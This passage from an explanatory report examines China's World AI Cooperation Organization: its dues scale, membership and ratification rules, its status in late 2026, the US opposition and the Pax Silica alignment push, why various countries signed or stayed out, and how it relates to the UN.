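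Members' dues follow the scale of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU sorts countries into ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed members. A country's class determines how many equal units it pays.

Suppose a large country pays 50 units and a very poor one pays half a unit. If the Council set the price of a unit at $20,000 (an invented figure), the large country would owe $1 million a year and the poor country $10,000. The actual bills could be quite different, because the Council may also consider economic development and ability to pay.

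Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. One practical advantage is that nearly every country already belongs to the UPU and has a class there, so WAICO would avoid a long argument over how to rank its members. The UPU also combines dues with voluntary contributions and fees for services, much as Article 9 does.

### Joining and leaving

Under Article 10, membership is open to all states, and the Council approves applications. Magliveras points out that there are no entry criteria, so a country can apply without an AI law, a safety institute or a record of protecting users' rights. The lack of criteria makes it easy for poorer countries to join, but it also prevents WAICO from using membership to encourage better regulation, unless the Council adds its own conditions.

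Under Article 17, a member that wants to leave must give written notice and set a departure date at least a year after the notice. Withdrawal does not cancel existing obligations, so the member would still have to pay any dues it owed.

### Why only three ratifications?

Article 15 sets the threshold for entry into force at three ratifications, which is very low for an organization that aims to be global. This means WAICO can start work while most of its signatories are still going through their domestic procedures. Parliaments and cabinets can take years to approve a treaty, and some never do. Magliveras notes that the Council of Europe concluded its AI convention in September 2024 but that no country had ratified it by the time he was writing, after WAICO's signing ceremony.

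The drawback is that a small group could make the early decisions. The first Council will have to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, set the scale of dues and consider membership applications. If China, Russia and one other country were the only members, China and Russia could do all of this over the third country's objection, because two of three votes is exactly two-thirds. Countries that ratified later would join after the basic rules had been set.

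Magliveras describes a three-member WAICO as little more than a bilateral arrangement, and thinks its future would be in doubt unless substantially more countries ratified the treaty. The concern is reasonable, but China has a strong incentive to avoid that outcome because it presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South, and a three-member Council would badly undermine that claim. China could reduce the risk by waiting for more countries to ratify before holding votes on the main rules, though the treaty provisions Magliveras describes do not require it to wait.

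### Is it operating?

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, less than four months after the signing, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said China was the first country to ratify it, which means no signatory had done so when Xi announced WAICO's establishment in July.

Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree to "accept" the agreement and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance normally has the same effect as ratification in treaty law, so Russia's consent should count toward the three.

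After approving a treaty at home, however, a country must normally deliver its consent formally to whoever keeps the treaty's records before that consent counts. The instruction to notify Beijing suggests that the Chinese government has this role. Other signatories may have approved the agreement with less publicity, so a third consent, and even entry into force, can't be ruled out.

Guo's remarks on 9 November are the best official evidence of WAICO's condition that autumn. He described China's ratification as a sign of its commitment to setting up the organization, and said China would work to get it running as an institution. His wording clearly suggests that WAICO was not yet operating. SESEC had similarly reported after the July signings that WAICO was still finalizing its leadership and governance.

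As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that WAICO had a head, a budget or staff, or that its Council had met. This would be expected if the treaty was not in force, because the Council consists of member states and there would not be any yet. China can still prepare an office in Shanghai, draft rules and consult the other signatories.

China can also provide its own AI aid before WAICO starts operating. Xi promised the 5,000 training places on behalf of China, so courses that begin before then would not be evidence that the organization is operating.

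## How have other governments responded, and why?

American officials oppose international governance of AI in general, and in August 2026 they were preparing to make partner countries choose between a US-led coalition and China's. WAICO has nonetheless gained 37 signatories besides China, many of which want AI from both powers. The publicly named signatories do not include Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

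### A quiet first year

No country is known to have announced before July 2026 that it would join WAICO. Germany and South Korea were among the countries at China's roundtable on the proposal in July 2025, but attending did not commit them to anything. In May 2026, Basu found that developing countries had not backed the proposed body, even though some used Chinese AI products and took part in China's seminars.

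Statements at a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025 suggest what some of them wanted. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, listed the proposed organization among China's contributions and promised developing countries 200 capacity-building programs on AI and the digital economy. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, praised China's 2024 UN resolution and warned against technological monopoly, but said AI governance must be anchored in the legitimacy of the UN system. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa had 18 percent of the world's population but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. Neither Asif nor Attaf mentioned China's proposed organization, according to the UN transcript, and both countries signed the agreement ten months later.

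One likely reason for the silence is that WAICO still had no charter, so governments could not know its voting rules or its dues.

### The American objection

The US government published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China's, so the US plan can't have been a response to the WAICO proposal. One of its policy actions is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes. The plan supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but criticizes many international efforts as burdensome or vague. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

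Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, spoke immediately after Ma at the Security Council. He said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. Kratsios argued that overregulation stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI for tyranny. He preferred to rely on citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the "independence and sovereignty of nations".

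Kratsios and Ma were both defending sovereignty, but Chinese officials invoke it against foreign pressure, including American technology restrictions, while Kratsios invoked it against international oversight.

American officials have since repeated the position. At an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was somewhat more flexible. He called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but said officials were discussing the benefits of working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure. They had not decided how to proceed.

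These statements would rule out American support for almost any global AI regulator, including one run by the UN. They apply less well to WAICO, whose treaty gives it no power to inspect companies or block models. American concern about China's AI diplomacy is mostly about dependence. In July 2026 a State Department spokesperson, talking about the spread of Chinese AI in general, told Semafor that China's promises of partnership give way to "dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and to poor technical standards.

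That concern extends to countries that have not signed anything. Decode39's *Washington’s warning to Rome* reported in August 2026 that the State Department was worried about Italy's participation in that year's World AI Conference. The head of Italy's digital agency took part, and a publicly funded industrial center from Turin was looking for Chinese partners. American officials feared that companies would adopt Chinese AI because it was cheap, before their governments had decided whether they wanted it.

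### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Pax Silica is a US-led grouping meant to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. It started in December 2025 with seven countries: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. A separate, looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, gained 35 signatories in June 2026.

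| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Launched in December 2025 | Treaty opened for signature in July 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that countries must ratify |
| Signatories in August 2026 | 25 | 38 |
| Main work | Supply chains, joint projects and export controls | Capacity building, matching supply with demand, and coordinating rules |

On 15 August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), officials wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

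The draft does not name China or WAICO, but an unnamed US official made the target fairly clear, telling Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner while signing up to an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. They had not sent it by 19 August, according to The Next Web. By early December there was no public sign that they had, and the draft should not be treated as settled American policy.

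China's embassy in Washington responded to the US demand that partners pick a side in the AI race by saying it opposed politicizing trade and technology, according to Michael West Media's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race with China*. In Chinese state media, Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (2026) cited observers who called the demand coercive and warned that it could split the global AI supply chain.

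The threat of exclusion might not work. Pax Silica members could lose access to shared investment opportunities. A country that has signed only the AI Opportunity Statement has agreed to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, and would have much less to lose.

American policy had also just given partners a reason to avoid relying only on American AI. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, disrupting foreign companies and governments that used them. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected this to push other countries toward Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer's government later restricts access.

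### Kazakhstan in both groups

In mid-August 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. American officials, drawn by its large reserves of critical minerals, had welcomed it to Pax Silica in June as the first member from Central Asia. It signed the WAICO Agreement a month later.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the World AI Conference on 17 July that he appreciated China's leadership in establishing WAICO and thought the organization could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, Xinhua reported. He was speaking at a Chinese event and was quoted by a Chinese state news agency, and his remarks don't explain why Kazakhstan wanted to be in both groups. Kazakhstan's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters.

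By joining both Pax Silica and WAICO, Kazakhstan could seek American investment in its mines and AI projects while also taking Chinese training, models and equipment. It also committed itself to little, since Pax Silica is non-binding and signing the WAICO Agreement does not by itself require a country to pay dues.

Kazakhstan also has some bargaining power because the United States wants suppliers of critical minerals other than China, which has used its dominance in them to retaliate against American tariffs. Expelling Kazakhstan would punish it for working with China, but would also weaken the supply chain that Pax Silica is supposed to build. American officials may hesitate over the letter partly for this reason, though none has said so.

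### Why other countries may have signed

Analysts have suggested why several other governments signed, mostly without citing those governments. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) links Serbia's signature to Chinese investment and argues that Ethiopia and Kenya "had little choice" because of their debts to China. Debt may have made it harder to refuse, but Hárs offers no evidence that China demanded a signature in return. He also finds it surprising that only ten African countries signed on 16 July, given China's influence in Africa. If debt were decisive, more of China's African borrowers would probably have signed.

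In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai emphasize China's commercial ties with Indonesia, which usually avoids taking sides between the United States and China. Alibaba and JD.com have invested in Indonesia's largest e-commerce platforms, and Huawei dominates its 5G networks. These ties make cooperation with China convenient, but Indonesia may still be following its traditional policy, because a nonaligned country can join a Chinese-led body and continue to work with American companies.

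Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the think tank CEIAS, thinks WAICO attracts governments because it might give them AI capabilities they lack, and that rapid changes in American policy make China look like the more predictable partner. Her explanation fits what Pakistan and Algeria said they needed in September 2025, well before they signed.

Officials in two African signatories were cautious about Chinese technology. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's information technology commission, told Semafor in July 2026 that "America leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up". He was developing a national AI system that local startups could build on with American or Chinese models. In Cameroon, the head of the government's IT agency described a pilot model for civil servants that runs on an IBM mainframe.

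Neither official was speaking for his government on WAICO. But their projects show that a country can sign China's agreement without choosing Chinese technology. Singapore, by contrast, has built its regional language model on Alibaba's Qwen while staying out of WAICO and helping to found Pax Silica.

### Who stayed out

None of the EU's 27 members is among the 37 signatories whose names are public. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, all founding members of Pax Silica, are also absent. Their ties to the United States are probably part of the reason, but that is an inference from the two lists. Three BRICS members are also missing: India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

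Some of these governments have stated views on AI that provide context but do not explain why they stayed out. At the Security Council in September 2025, Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis said the UN had a "historic responsibility" to guide AI. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, also supported work through the UN and promoted his country's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced models. Both spoke before the WAICO treaty existed.

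In June 2026 Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through cooperation with "trusted partners". He was discussing access to American technology while in Washington for meetings that included a Pax Silica event. His remark is consistent with either staying out of a Chinese-led organization or joining one alongside an American group, so it does not show the UAE's position on WAICO.

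One explanation Hárs offers is that the EU's approach, based on the binding rules of its AI Act, is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO. A difference in outlook is plausible, but there is no direct legal conflict yet because WAICO has not made any rules. He also suggests that Xi's emphasis on the Global South may have made richer countries feel that the organization was not meant for them.

To explain India's response, Hárs points to Pakistan's membership and India's interest in European regulation. Tension with Pakistan may have contributed, especially after China supplied many of the weapons Pakistan used in its 2025 conflict with India. But that tension can't be the whole explanation, because both countries belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, where China also has a leading role.

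The pattern in Southeast Asia is also hard to explain simply. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed, while the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste are not on the public list. Hárs attributes the Philippines' absence to its dispute with China in the South China Sea. But Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei have competing claims there too, and all three signed. He calls Thailand's absence a mystery, given its close relations with China.

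A Chinese official said privately that China planned to expand WAICO's membership greatly, mostly within the Global South, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

### Does WAICO compete with the UN?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded favorably to WAICO. He attended the signing, and in a speech the next day he called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

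When Guterres called WAICO a natural development of a Chinese initiative, he was describing where it came from, and Hárs notes that he did not explicitly endorse it. Golestan Radwan, the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, was similarly careful at the conference. In an interview for CGTN's *World AI Conference*, she said the world needed more cooperation on AI, but added that the UN "also has a lot to contribute".

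Guterres also continued to seek a broader arrangement, calling on countries on 23 November 2026 to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That suggests he did not see WAICO, which 38 countries had signed by then, as sufficient.

China still answers the charge of rivalry as Ma did in 2025, by saying that WAICO complements the UN. Chinese officials also called it a "useful supplement" that year, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, repeated that China supports the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance, as China Daily (2026) reported. But WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based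 AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out.

China's account is credible for training and for matching suppliers with buyers, which are not the job of the UN's new panel or Dialogue. The risk of competition is greater in standards and rules, where WAICO also has a role. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues that China supports the parts of the UN system that governments dominate but is less enthusiastic about forums that include companies and civil society. In his view, WAICO could make China's approach seem normal to its members, who would then promote that approach in more influential bodies. WAICO could do this without replacing the UN.

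### Three readings of WAICO's purpose

Basu expects China to use WAICO as a caucus, building agreement among its members and then coordinating their positions at the UN. Blablová also sees it as a possible "standing constituency" for China there. WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's member states, too few to win a vote in the General Assembly on their own but enough to give a proposal strong initial support.

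But China already has other ways to do this, including its Group of Friends on AI capacity building at the UN. Semafor reported that at a UN conference in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives also used a newer caucus, the Group of Friends of Global Governance, to promote open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. WAICO could add a permanent staff and an annual meeting to such efforts. It is too new to judge, and the best test would be whether its members begin to submit joint proposals or vote together on AI more often than they did before.

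Cronin and Lai argue that WAICO's training, standards and infrastructure aid would lead countries to build on Chinese chips, cloud services and models, and that each layer they adopted would make leaving harder. Chatham House also describes the reverse effect, in which popular open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, make other governments take China more seriously when it proposes rules.

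The models are spreading. The Next Web reports more than three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma across 2026. Download counts are a rough guide, since one user can download a model many times. People were already downloading these models in huge numbers before WAICO existed, so WAICO can't be the cause and may not be necessary for further growth.

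Cronin and Lai's argument is stronger for infrastructure than for models. A user can modify an open-weight model or run it on American hardware, but replacing a national cloud system or a 5G network is expensive. WAICO's role in matching supply with demand could help Chinese companies sell such systems. Companies from other member countries could also use the matching, and WAICO's Council has not yet decided how it would work.

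China could also weaken this channel by restricting its best models, which would make its offer to WAICO members less attractive. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights, according to Chatham House. Even wide adoption may not bring in much money. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told CEIAS that developers who give away their models' weights find it hard to charge a lasting premium.

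In August 2026, Blablová described WAICO as mostly an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. The projects Xi announced at the World AI Conference support her view, since similar work was under way before any country signed the treaty.

This reading fits the evidence from 2026 best, partly because WAICO has had little chance to do anything else. It doesn't fully explain why China wanted a treaty with a voting Council, since a framework for bilateral projects needs neither. If the Council begins to choose projects that China would not have funded alone, or adopts standards that members then use at home, WAICO will be more than Blablová describes.
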